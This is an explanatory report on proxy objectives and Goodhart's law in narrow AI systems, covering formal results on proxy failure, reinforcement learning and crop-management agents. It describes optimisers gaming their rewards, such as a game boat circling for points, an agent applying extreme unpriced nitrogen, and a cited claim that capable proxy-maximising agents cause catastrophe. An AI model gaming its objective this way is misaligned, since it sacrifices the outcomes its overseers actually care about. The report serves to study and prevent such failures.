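# Proxy objectives in narrow AI systems, with crop yield, test scores, recidivism and profit as stand-ins for value

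## What a proxy objective is and how a system comes to have one

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that an AI system predicts or maximises in place of something that people care about but cannot easily measure. Farm software may raise the kilograms of grain per hectare, although the farmer also wants healthy soil and clean water. A court's risk score may predict re-arrest, although the judge wants to know about crime. Exam marks stand in for education, and profit for the worth of what a business does. Economists, psychologists and management scholars studied such substitutions long before machine learning. Machine learning made the subject more important because training a model consists of improving a number.

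### The basic terms

Suppose a school district wants to find the pupils who need extra help in mathematics. Its developers write a program that takes in each pupil's attendance, homework and past marks and returns a list of names for tutoring. The program is a *narrow AI system*, one that people build or deploy for a single kind of task. (A general-purpose language model is narrow in this sense too, if the district uses it only to draw up the list.)

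The district wants pupils to understand mathematics and still be able to use it years later. This is its *intended value*, the goal it wants the program to serve. No database records this, but the district has several years of results from its end-of-year exam, so the developers use the exam score as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended value. The *label*, the recorded outcome from which a predictive system learns, is whether each former pupil scored below the pass mark. An *objective* is the quantity that developers train or tell a system to predict accurately, maximise or minimise. Here that quantity is exam failure, and training adjusts the program until it makes few mistakes in predicting which past pupils failed.

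A program that predicts exam results almost perfectly may still send tutors to the wrong children, because some pupils understand the material but panic in the exam, and others pass by memorising procedures. How much this matters depends on the exam's *construct validity*, the degree to which it captures the concept its users say it measures. The program's accuracy cannot establish the exam's validity, because the developers compute accuracy against the same exam results.

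Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three levels of description for such a system. The "ideal specification" is what the designer wants, the "design specification" is the objective the designer writes down, and the "revealed specification" is what the system does in use. With the usual machine learning methods, designers have to write down a simplified stand-in, and Rudner and Toner think a good one is harder to find as the task grows more complex. But they also note that much of the field's progress came on tasks with good-enough proxies. For image recognition, "misclassify as few of these labelled pictures as possible" worked well.

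### Predicting, acting and judging

The tutoring program only predicts its proxy, as a court's risk score does. Predicting an exam result does not distort the exam, so the usual fault is in the label. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a case in which Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the entries in medical records that best predict a stroke. The strongest predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records showed strokes only as billing codes, which a patient acquires only by seeing a doctor and getting the right tests, and that depends on insurance, time off work and the doctor's own biases. The model had largely identified people who use a lot of health care.

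Now suppose the district buys a second program, which chooses each pupil's exercises to raise the exam score, much as crop-management software chooses water and fertiliser to raise yield. Such a program searches for the actions that raise the score most, whether or not they improve understanding. Even if every exam is marked correctly, the score can rise without understanding because of *omitted features*, which are things that matter to the intended value but are not part of the proxy. Rudner and Toner cite a boat in a racing video game that earned the most points by circling in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire, and never finishing the race.

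If the district also rates its teachers by their pupils' scores, the teachers know about the measure and have a stake in it. Thomas and Uminsky draw on Bevan and Hood's study of English hospitals in the 2000s, when the government set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room. Others kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients saw someone within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had. So service got worse in areas the targets did not cover, and the official record became less reliable.

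One number can serve all three purposes, but its success at one is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. An exam score might predict later achievement very well among pupils who had ordinary lessons, but much less well once a program drills pupils for the exam or teachers' jobs depend on the scores.

### Four common proxies

| Proxy | What someone records | What it stands for | What it omits |
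|---|---|---|---|
| Crop yield | Weight of the harvest per hectare | Productive farming that can continue | Fertiliser run-off, water use, the state of the soil, the farmer's costs |
| Test scores | Marks on a standardised exam | Knowledge and skills | Subjects and abilities outside the exam, and whether the learning lasts |
| Recidivism rate | Share of people whom police arrest again within a set period, often two years | Public safety and people's success in leaving crime | Crimes that lead to no arrest, arrests of innocent people, the harm that detention does |
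| Profit | Revenue minus the firm's own costs | The worth of what the firm does | Losses that fall on customers, workers, rivals or neighbours |

The last entry in the table describes *external costs*, which are harms to people whose losses the objective does not count. Profit is also the objective in the table that people are most likely to say is not a proxy, since an owner may simply want the money. Whether a quantity counts as a proxy depends on whose purposes one has in mind. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) lists profit as both a goal and a proxy. Managers inside a firm pursue profit as the goal through performance indicators and quarterly returns, while across an economy profit is a proxy for prosperity and wellbeing.

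### Why designers use proxies

Often the value is too hard to observe. John and colleagues describe Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials wanted fewer rats because they feared plague. The officials could not continuously count the rats in the sewers, and they would not have known whom to pay from such a count. They could count dead rats, and later rats' tails, so they paid a bounty for those. Residents brought in tails by the thousand. Soon people noticed live rats without tails, and some residents had begun to breed rats.

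Other values can't be measured until after the decisions that depend on them. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the example of academic journal editors, who would like to know whether a finding will hold up when others repeat the study but must accept or reject the paper before anyone can know. Businesses face the same delay. As Thomas and Uminsky recount, the American bank Wells Fargo cared about long-term customer relations and tracked cross-selling, the number of products each customer held. Under intense pressure to raise that number, employees opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without the customers' consent.

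People also disagree about some values. A judge may want to protect the public, treat like cases alike and keep families together, but there is no agreed formula for trading one aim against another. Anyone who has to choose consistently among options must still rank them, and John and colleagues observe that a ranking implies a single scale, even if that scale summarises many inputs. They grant that some goals cannot be reduced to a single scale. Training a model nevertheless requires one number to improve, so somebody has to supply it.

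The most common reason a system has a proxy objective is that the data for it already exist. Someone has collected arrest records, exam results and company accounts for another purpose, and a team with a deadline starts with them.

### How data scientists pick a target

For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied this stage by interviewing fifteen data scientists, eight from education and seven from health care. The interviews took place between September and December 2023 and lasted about an hour each. Participants first described a past project and how the team chose its "target variable", the outcome the model would predict. They then worked through a hypothetical task, such as choosing which of several recorded outcomes best identifies students who are "academically at-risk". "Bricolage" is Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at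 hand.

That is largely what the participants did. They weighed validity against four other criteria: predictive performance, simplicity, the resources required, and portability, meaning how easily another school or clinic could use the same definition. When a target fell short, they reworked it in one of five ways:

- *Piggybacking* means borrowing a formulation from earlier work. A developer of essay-scoring software adopted the field's standard accuracy measure and found that the resulting model almost never awarded the top mark of six, while some students wrote dozens of drafts trying to get it.
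- *Composing* means combining several outcomes. One participant predicted students' grades from their admission test scores and read a shortfall as poor "academic work ethic".
- *Swapping* means changing the outcome. A participant who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and moved to kidney function.
- *Bridging* means using a cheap measure and checking it against a better one. A team at an online mathematics platform estimated reading ability from pupils' behaviour in an early lesson, then compared the estimates with real test scores from the few schools that had them.
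- *Refining* means adjusting the definition. One participant and a veterinarian revised their rules for identifying a disease in animals' records 20 to 30 times, and accepted that about 10% of cases would stay mislabelled.

In the kidney example, the blood markers used as inputs were closely related to the definition of the outcome, so part of the model's success may have been circular. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, and said that a clinical system would need more care. Only one participant abandoned a project over validity. That project's model was meant to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. But doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, and the clinic meant to use the model on everyone.

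Guerdan and colleagues found that participants relaxed their standards for validity more readily than their standards for prediction. One participant would proceed only if a model reached 0.7 on a common measure of how well it ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but nobody reported a comparable cut-off for validity. The researchers' explanation is that a single number can summarize predictive performance but not validity. If so, the choice of a proxy can be distorted in the same way as its later use, because people focus on whatever is measured by a single number.

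The study does not show how common this is, because the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and relied on what people remembered. They also did not test whether the finished targets were valid. They are fairly sympathetic to the tinkering. In measurement textbooks, the analyst defines a concept, designs a measure and then collects data, but most of these teams had no means to collect any. The researchers would prefer that teams set minimum standards for each criterion before they start.

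### From Goodhart's law to proxy failure

Writers on this subject tend to conflate several older ideas under the name *Goodhart's law*, which broadly holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. The ideas differ on what goes wrong.

In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr criticised people who reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another, as universities do when they hope for good teaching but promote staff for research. Such rewards are misdirected from the start, so the problem can arise without anything breaking down. Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so.

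In the early 1970s central banks set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock could explain some of this, but the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart concluded that such a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart (2015), in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, calls this a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, later gave it some support by reporting a comparison of developed economies in which the targeted measure of money behaved differently from the others in each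 country. Goodhart adds that the authorities may change their behaviour too, because they want to show that they met their target.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had presented his version at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the published text, argues that the more officials rely on a social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second claim goes beyond Goodhart's because it covers damage to the institution as well as to the statistic. Campbell's police example shows both kinds of damage. Some places judged their police by the share of crimes solved. Officers could improve the figure by not recording complaints until they had solved them. They could also help a burglar get a lighter sentence in return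 for confessing to other burglaries, some of which he had probably never committed. Campbell took this evidence seriously, though he described it as mostly anecdotal.

The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Strathern (1997) was writing about the audit of British universities, and her broader claim that auditing "jeopardizes the life it audits" was close to Campbell's. Her wording of the law allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart described a tendency in statistical relationships.

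Thomas and Uminsky applied the idea to AI. They argue that in deep learning the measure is the target by definition, because training a model means improving a numerical measure of its performance. They add that people will game metrics, that metrics favour the short term, and that technology companies collect many of theirs in settings designed to be addictive. Their cases are ones that went wrong, so they are useful for understanding how metrics fail but are poor evidence of how often that happens. Thomas and Uminsky do not consider every such proxy a mistake. They recommend using several metrics at once, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system affects.

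John and colleagues give the most general account, which they call *proxy failure*. Others had sorted Goodhart's effect into four kinds, but they look for one mechanism behind cases as different as school exams, drug addiction and the peacock's tail. They propose that pressure on a proxy arises when rewards or selection depend on it and the system is complex enough that some ways of raising the proxy do little for the goal. No one has to intend this, because blind selection can find those ways as well as someone deliberately gaming the proxy can. They concede that the link with complexity still needs rigorous testing, and say that other forces can keep the pressure in check.

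Some writers count any divergence between proxy and goal as proxy failure, even a partial one. In a stricter sense, proxy failure occurs only when pushing the proxy further lowers the intended value. Whether this happens depends on what the proxy omits and on the *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard and how widely a system or an organisation searches for ways to improve the number.

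## Why improving a proxy can lower the value it stands for

Goodhart's law predicts that a proxy becomes less reliable under pressure to improve it. Often the value it stands for still rises, but by less than the proxy. In other cases the value falls, and mathematicians and philosophers have worked out some of the conditions under which this happens.

### Four Goodhart effects

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. The basketball cases here come from *New paper* (2018), an announcement of their work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety.

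- The *regressional* effect: choosing the options with the highest proxy also means choosing those with the most flattering errors. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6'3".
- The *extremal* effect: very high values of the proxy may occur only in unusual conditions, where the old relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", had a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
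- The *causal* effect: someone raises the proxy by a route that does nothing for the goal. A person who wants to be taller, and notices that good basketball players are tall, will not grow by practising basketball.
- The *adversarial* effect: other people with aims of their own respond to the proxy. Aspiring professional players might lie about their height.

A program that only ranks pupils for tutoring can be subject to the regressional and extremal effects, because selection alone can produce both. The causal effect requires an action that changes the world, and the adversarial effect requires other people whose interests depend on the measure.

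Manheim and Garrabrant trace the extremal effect to two sources. Analysts may have fitted too simple a formula to ordinary cases, as a straight line matches a gentle curve only over a short stretch. Or the relationship between the proxy and the value may change at some point. For example, a wind gauge can read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so damage at the top of its scale is worse than one would expect from the readings.

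One of their causal cases concerns two school tests whose scores correlate partly because some pupils are good at tests in general. If a teacher trains the whole class in test technique, a score on one test may become a weaker guide to the score on the other. In another case, a developer who builds many windmills where a model predicts strong wind may slow the wind enough to make the model wrong. For the adversarial effect, they cite the supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras, much as residents of Hanoi bred rats.

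*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's original list, argues that the regressional effect is not really Goodhart's law and that the list does not highlight several kinds of failure that arise when one party acts on behalf of another. A worked example gives the first objection some support.

### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose a school district tries out 100 teaching programmes and keeps the one with the largest gain in exam scores. Each programme has a true value, and the measured gain equals that value plus an error:

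proxy = value + error

Suppose value and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their variances add, so the proxy has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning programme scores about 2.5 × 1.41, or 3.5, on the proxy.

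The chosen programme's true value averages only about 1.8. Value and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give the general formula for high scores in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. If *a* is the variance of the value, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance (how far the two move together), then the value's share of the score is (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*), which is 1/2 here. If the district could have observed value directly, it would have found a programme worth about 2.5.

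So the district will be disappointed, but it has still done much better than by choosing at random, which would have given an average value of 0. Searching more programmes would raise the value further. With 10,000 programmes, the winner would score about 5.4 on the proxy and 2.7 on value, though the gap between the two would widen from 1.8 to 2.7. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this pattern "benign" because the value keeps rising even as the proxy becomes nearly useless for ranking the options at the very top.

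The benign result depends on how the errors are distributed. Very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve, but they do occasionally occur under a *heavy-tailed* distribution. Suppose a clerk occasionally types 500 instead of 5 when recording a programme's score. Among 100 programmes there may be no such error, and the programme with the highest score is probably good. Among 10,000 there probably is one, and the district adopts a programme because its score was mistyped. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are independent of the value and have sufficiently heavier tails, ever stricter selection brings the expected value back to that of an option chosen at random.

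The value may rise a long way before it drops. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a goal that varies evenly between 0 and 1, combined with errors that follow a power law, a common type of heavy-tailed distribution. As selection became stricter, the expected goal first increased, then fell sharply towards its unselected average. From results of this kind they derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be:

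| Correlation between proxy and goal | Strictest safe selection |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Top 49% |
| 0.99 | Top 14% |
| 0.99995 | Top 1% |

These figures apply to proxies with heavy-tailed errors, not to proxies in general. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's corresponding bound for bell-shaped errors allows far stronger selection. At a correlation of 0.99, the proxy would remain informative until someone selected fewer than about one option in 50 billion. Two proxies with the same correlation can therefore carry very different risks, depending on how their errors are distributed.

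In all these cases, selecting by the proxy is at worst no better than choosing at random. It can be worse than random if the largest errors belong to the worst options. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which raising the proxy drives the goal towards its lowest possible value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the goal has no lowest value, the loss can be unlimited, even when the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

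El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation program and a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already watched. The measure underestimated how strong this drift was. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, which most analysts would consider good. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while another version scored 56,539 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the simulation to argue against testing a program only on fixed historical data, which cannot show how the program will change its users. They do not regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

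It is still unclear how often real proxies have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues looked at two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers as a stand-in for human judgement. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that those errors are independent of the value, and they note that heavy tails are common elsewhere.

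### What happens to the features a proxy omits

This report has so far treated the difference between proxy and value as an error attached to each option. Another problem is that a system may be able to improve its proxy by using up features the proxy omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a simple model of this.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that a person cares about. More of any feature is better, and each has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. Resources are limited, and raising any feature uses some of them. The person has a machine improve the world, but gives it a proxy that depends on only some of the features. The machine then raises the proxy step by step, as far as the resources allow.

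Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and the total value is the sum of these four quantities. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the model requires the squares of the four quantities to add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, while wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. The designers include revenue and engagement quality in the proxy and leave out diversity and wellbeing.

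Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its floor there. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the machine has settled, with the proxy as high as it can go, but wellbeing is still above its floor.
2. Lower wellbeing by a small amount. The proxy does not depend on wellbeing, so it stays the same.
3. Lower wellbeing uses fewer resources, so there is now a little to spare.
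4. Spend the spare resources on revenue. The proxy goes up.
5. The proxy was therefore not as high as it could go, which contradicts the first step. Since the same argument applies to any omitted feature, none of them can be above its floor.

The proof holds however much people value wellbeing, and the machine would give up all of it for a tiny gain in revenue. If no feature can go below zero, total value is highest, at 20, when each of the four features is at 5. Maximising revenue plus engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each but leaves diversity and wellbeing at zero, so the total is about 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran their example, total value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. Whichever two features they chose for the proxy, the community eventually ended up worse off than at the start.

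A critic might question the third step, which assumes that lowering an omitted feature always frees something the machine can use for the proxy. This is plausible for attention or money, where using more for one purpose leaves less for another. It is less plausible where the proxy depends on the omitted feature. For instance, if unhappy users leave the site and advertising revenue falls as a result, the machine would have a reason to protect wellbeing, though only as far as revenue required.

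### When the loss outweighs the gain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that bringing every omitted feature to its floor is not always bad. The floors may be high, or the omitted features may matter little. They add a condition called *Compactness* to guarantee harm. For any chosen level of value, the set of states that are at least that good and achievable with the available resources, ignoring the floors, must include its own boundary and not extend infinitely in any direction. Loosely, changing the world further and further in one direction must eventually require too many resources or bring value below the chosen level. The condition is met, for example, if each further increase in a feature adds less value relative to the resources it requires.

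They prove that, given Compactness, for any level of value, maximising an incomplete proxy will push value below that level if the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. They also prove the converse, that if this holds for every incomplete proxy, Compactness must be true.

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks that this is the wrong condition, and uses a case with two features to explain why. Let *x* be happiness and *y* beauty, with a true value of *x* + *y*. Neither can go below 0, and the resource limit is

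2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each further unit of a feature doubles the resources that feature requires, so the best achievable state has equal amounts of both, with *x* and *y* at about 3.32 and a value of about 6.64. But the proxy includes only happiness (*x*), because it is easier to measure than beauty (*y*).

Suppose that the world starts at (3, 3), where the value is 6. This uses only 8 + 8 = 16 of the 20 units of resources. One route to the maximum of the proxy is to spend what is left over and then to give up beauty one unit at a time:

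| Stage | x (the proxy) | y | Resources used | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Spend the spare resources on x | 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| Cut y to 2 | 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| Cut y to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| Cut y to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every stage, while the true value peaks early and ends well below where it began. Giving up the last unit of beauty adds less than a tenth of a unit of happiness. Other routes that maximise *x* end at the same point.

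If the world instead starts at (2, 2), its value is 4. The spare resources raise *x* to 4 and the value to 6. The value then falls as before, stopping at 4.25. Maximising the proxy loses most of the gain, but the world still ends up slightly better than it started.

Neth's first objection is that Compactness is too weak to explain proxy failure. The example meets this condition from either starting point, yet from (2, 2) the value ends up higher than it started because the floor under *y* prevents a loss. If *y* could fall to −3, *x* would reach about 4.31 and the value would drop to about 1.31. The theorem covers what would happen if the floors were low enough, but in a given case they may not be.

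The second objection is that Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth passes *x* + *y* through an S-shaped curve, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. This preserves the ranking of states, and maximising *x* leads to the same poor outcome. But Compactness is now false. Since no state can be worse than 0, every feasible state is "at least that good", and with the floors set aside the feasible states extend downwards without end. Compactness does not seem to capture what goes wrong, since a change of scale can make it false.

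Neth proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best feasible state, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy pushes every omitted feature down to its floor, so under Minimal Balance it cannot reach the best outcome. The example meets this condition because *y* is 3.32 in the best state. This holds whatever state the world starts in, so Minimal Balance cannot show whether the proxy leaves people worse off than they already are.

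If *Actual Balance* holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they were at the start. The condition holds if some omitted feature is above its floor now and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Without any beauty, the value can be at most 4.25, so the condition is met from (3, 3), where the value is 6, but not from (2, 2), where it is 4.

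Actual Balance and Minimal Balance also need weaker assumptions about value than Compactness does. Compactness needs a numerical scale on which it makes sense to compare the sizes of gains and losses. Actual Balance needs only that people can rank states as better or worse, and Minimal Balance that they can identify the best ones.

Actual Balance arguably assumes most of what Neth wants to prove, because the conclusion follows at once if losing a feature entirely would be worse than the present and maximising the proxy means losing it entirely. The condition is still useful because people can ask whether it holds for a particular proxy. Neth's example is an academic department that counts publications. The department might accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them. But if no number of papers could make up for a total lack of significance, Actual Balance holds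 and the department should not maximise the count.

Neth also suggests two ways to measure the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best achievable value minus the value that results from maximising the proxy. In the example it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Finding out and pursuing the true value is worthwhile if doing so would lose less value than this. *Actual proxy loss* compares the value after maximising the proxy with the value at the starting point. In the example, value falls by 1.75 from (3, 3) but rises by 0.25 from (2, 2).

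These theorems describe the state that a system approaches if it goes on improving the proxy indefinitely. They don't show how soon the value begins to fall, or whether a real system would get that far. The basic model leaves out uncertainty and other people who might respond strategically. It also assumes that the optimiser causes every change in the world, whereas in practice other forces may keep an omitted feature from falling to its minimum. The model fits proxies that omit part of the goal better than those that merely correlate with it. Neth accepts all of this, and concludes that using a proxy may be fine if one does not optimise too hard.

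*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Its main result is that unless designers put an astronomical amount of information into a proxy, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy brings about a catastrophe, and would have done better to ignore it. A second result, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law", is that for any amount of information there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent can improve on the present. The result proves only that such a proxy exists, so designers would still have to find it and judge how tight the constraint should be.

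### Why reward rises before it falls

In Neth's example, the value peaked when the spare resources ran out. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar rise and fall in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They treat the reward the program receives as a proxy for a true reward that the designers cannot write down, and use geometry to explain the rise and fall.

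A *policy* is the program's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it leads the program to take each action in each situation, giving less weight to actions further in the future. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat sides. A reward function corresponds to a direction through this solid, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two disagree.

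Suppose a learner stands in the middle of a flat, walled field. The proxy is distance east, and the true reward is distance in a direction 60 degrees north of east. The learner walks due east, because that raises the proxy fastest, and each step also raises the true reward by half a step. Then it reaches a wall that runs south-east. The fastest way to go further east is now to follow the wall, and each step along it gains about 0.7 on the proxy but loses about 0.26 of true reward.

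If the true direction had been only 30 degrees from east, each step along the wall would have gained 0.26 of true reward. So a closer proxy can keep raising true reward after hitting a wall where a poorer one would start to lower it. A real learning problem has many walls, and at each one the learner changes direction and may start to lose true reward. As optimisation continues, each turn bends the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly and a loss of true reward becomes more likely.

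Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated environments. Some were grids that the program had to cross, in one case along the edge of a cliff, and others were trees or random networks of situations. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then increased the optimisation pressure in stages, from nearly random behaviour towards the best policy for the proxy.

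The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, it was no lower at full pressure than at any earlier stage. Drops were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and smaller when the program gave less weight to future rewards. The number of situations in the environment made little difference. The 19.3% depends on how the researchers generated their environments and proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often real systems fail. The experiments show that the pattern can arise without cheating or a strategic response, but that it is far from inevitable.

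The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. The designers first choose an angle they are confident is at least as large as the one between the proxy and the true reward. During training they track how much the proxy improves for each unit of change in the policy, as a fraction of the fastest improvement possible. They stop as soon as this fraction falls below the sine of the chosen angle. In the walled field, the fraction along the wall is about 0.71, so the learner should stop on reaching the wall if the chosen angle is 60 degrees, whose sine is about 0.87, but can continue along it if the angle is 30 degrees, whose sine is 0.5.

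With this rule the true reward never fell in any of the experiments. But the rule stops the learner as soon as any true reward within the chosen angle would start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. In the field, the true direction might have been 60 degrees south of east, in which case the learner should have kept following the wall. On average the rule gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward, with the smallest losses in the random networks and the largest beside the cliff. That is a large loss, given that about four-fifths of the experiments had no drop to prevent. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

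The guarantee also fails if the designers choose too small an angle, and the program may then do as badly as one that never stops early. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from what the designers know about how they obtained the proxy, or from some direct assessments of the true reward, such as expert judgements. The second approach requires some way of recognising the intended value, even if it is too slow or expensive to use in training.

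## Crop yield and the costs it leaves out

Farming is a convenient place to test proxy objectives, because crop simulators calculate both the harvest and some of the harm that a yield figure omits. Researchers can train a program to maximize profit alone and then check how much nitrogen washed out of the soil.

### How a crop-management agent works

A *crop simulator* is a program that calculates, day by day, how plants grow in a particular soil and climate. A *crop-management agent* is a second program that decides how much fertiliser and water to give them. Before each decision, the agent receives readings from the simulated field, such as rainfall, soil moisture and the number of leaves. The simulator then moves forward in time, and the cycle repeats until harvest.

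The agent learns by reinforcement learning over many simulated seasons. Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern (2025) explain in *WOFOSTGym* that nobody trains such agents on real farms because growing seasons are too long and a program that experiments freely could kill the crop or degrade the soil. Learning is difficult even in a simulator because the agent receives the yield figure only at harvest, months after the choices that produced it.

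An early example comes from Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. Their agent made a decision every day, choosing among five doses of nitrogen (from 0 to 160 kg per hectare) and five amounts of water. Its reward over a season, leaving aside a small discount for later days, was

reward = *w*₁ × yield − *w*₂ × nitrogen − *w*₃ × water − *w*₄ × leached nitrate

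The agent was penalized for nitrogen, water and leaching on the day they occurred and rewarded for yield at harvest. *Leaching* occurs when water carries nitrate, a form of nitrogen, down through the soil, which pollutes waterways and degrades soil. The four weights set how much each quantity counted, and Tao and colleagues could give the same agent a different objective by changing them.

The weights were set to 0.158, 0.79, 1.1 and 0 to represent profit in dollars per hectare, so a kilogram of maize earned about 16 cents and a kilogram of nitrogen cost 79 cents. The last weight, for leaching, was zero because leaching costs the farmer nothing directly.

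### What happened when nitrogen was free

Tao and colleagues simulated a maize field in Florida with the weather of 1982. For comparison, they simulated a farmer who followed a production guide by local experts. They then trained agents on five objectives:

| Objective | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Water (L/m²) | Leached nitrate (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) | Profit at normal prices ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
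| None (ordinary practice) | 360 | 394 | 213 | 10,772 | 984 |
| Profit | 200 | 120 | 36 | 10,852 | 1,425 |
| Profit, with free nitrogen | 19,920 | 108 | 6,205 | 10,865 | about −14,000 |
| Profit, with free water | 200 | 732 | 59 | 11,244 | 813 |
| Profit, with nitrogen at double the price | 160 | 102 | 35 | 10,358 | 1,398 |
| Yield, inputs and leaching | 200 | 138 | 39 | 10,926 | 1,417 |

When nitrogen was priced at zero, the agent used 55 times as much of it as ordinary practice does, equivalent to applying the largest possible dose on about 125 days. It produced 13 kg more maize than the agent trained on profit, and the extra maize was worth about $2. At the normal price, the nitrogen would have cost nearly $16,000.

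In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, a machine sacrifices the features its proxy omits because this frees resources for the proxy. Here the agent gained almost nothing from the extra nitrogen, but its reward no longer favoured a smaller dose. An agent can therefore use an extreme amount of an unpriced input even when the excess is nearly useless. Free water had a milder effect. The agent used six times as much as the profit-trained agent, and its harvest was about 4% larger.

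The profit objective gave leaching no weight, yet leaching fell by 83%, from 213 to 36 kg. The agent had to pay for nitrogen and water, so it used less of both, and less water carried less nitrate downwards. Nitrogen use fell by 160 kg and leaching by 177 kg, which suggests that most of the nitrogen the agent saved would never have reached the crop. A better proxy can therefore reduce a harm it leaves out, if the harm comes from wasting something whose cost the proxy includes.

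Prices matched harm only loosely, however. When Tao and colleagues let an agent control only the water and kept the guide's fertiliser schedule, profit rose to $1,351, which was most of the full gain. Controlling nitrogen alone raised it to only $1,062. When the objective included leaching, controlling nitrogen alone produced the larger improvement. A farmer interested only in profit would therefore have most reason to fix the irrigation and could leave the fertiliser schedule unchanged. Doubling the price of nitrogen reduced leaching by only 1 kg, while yield fell by about 5%.

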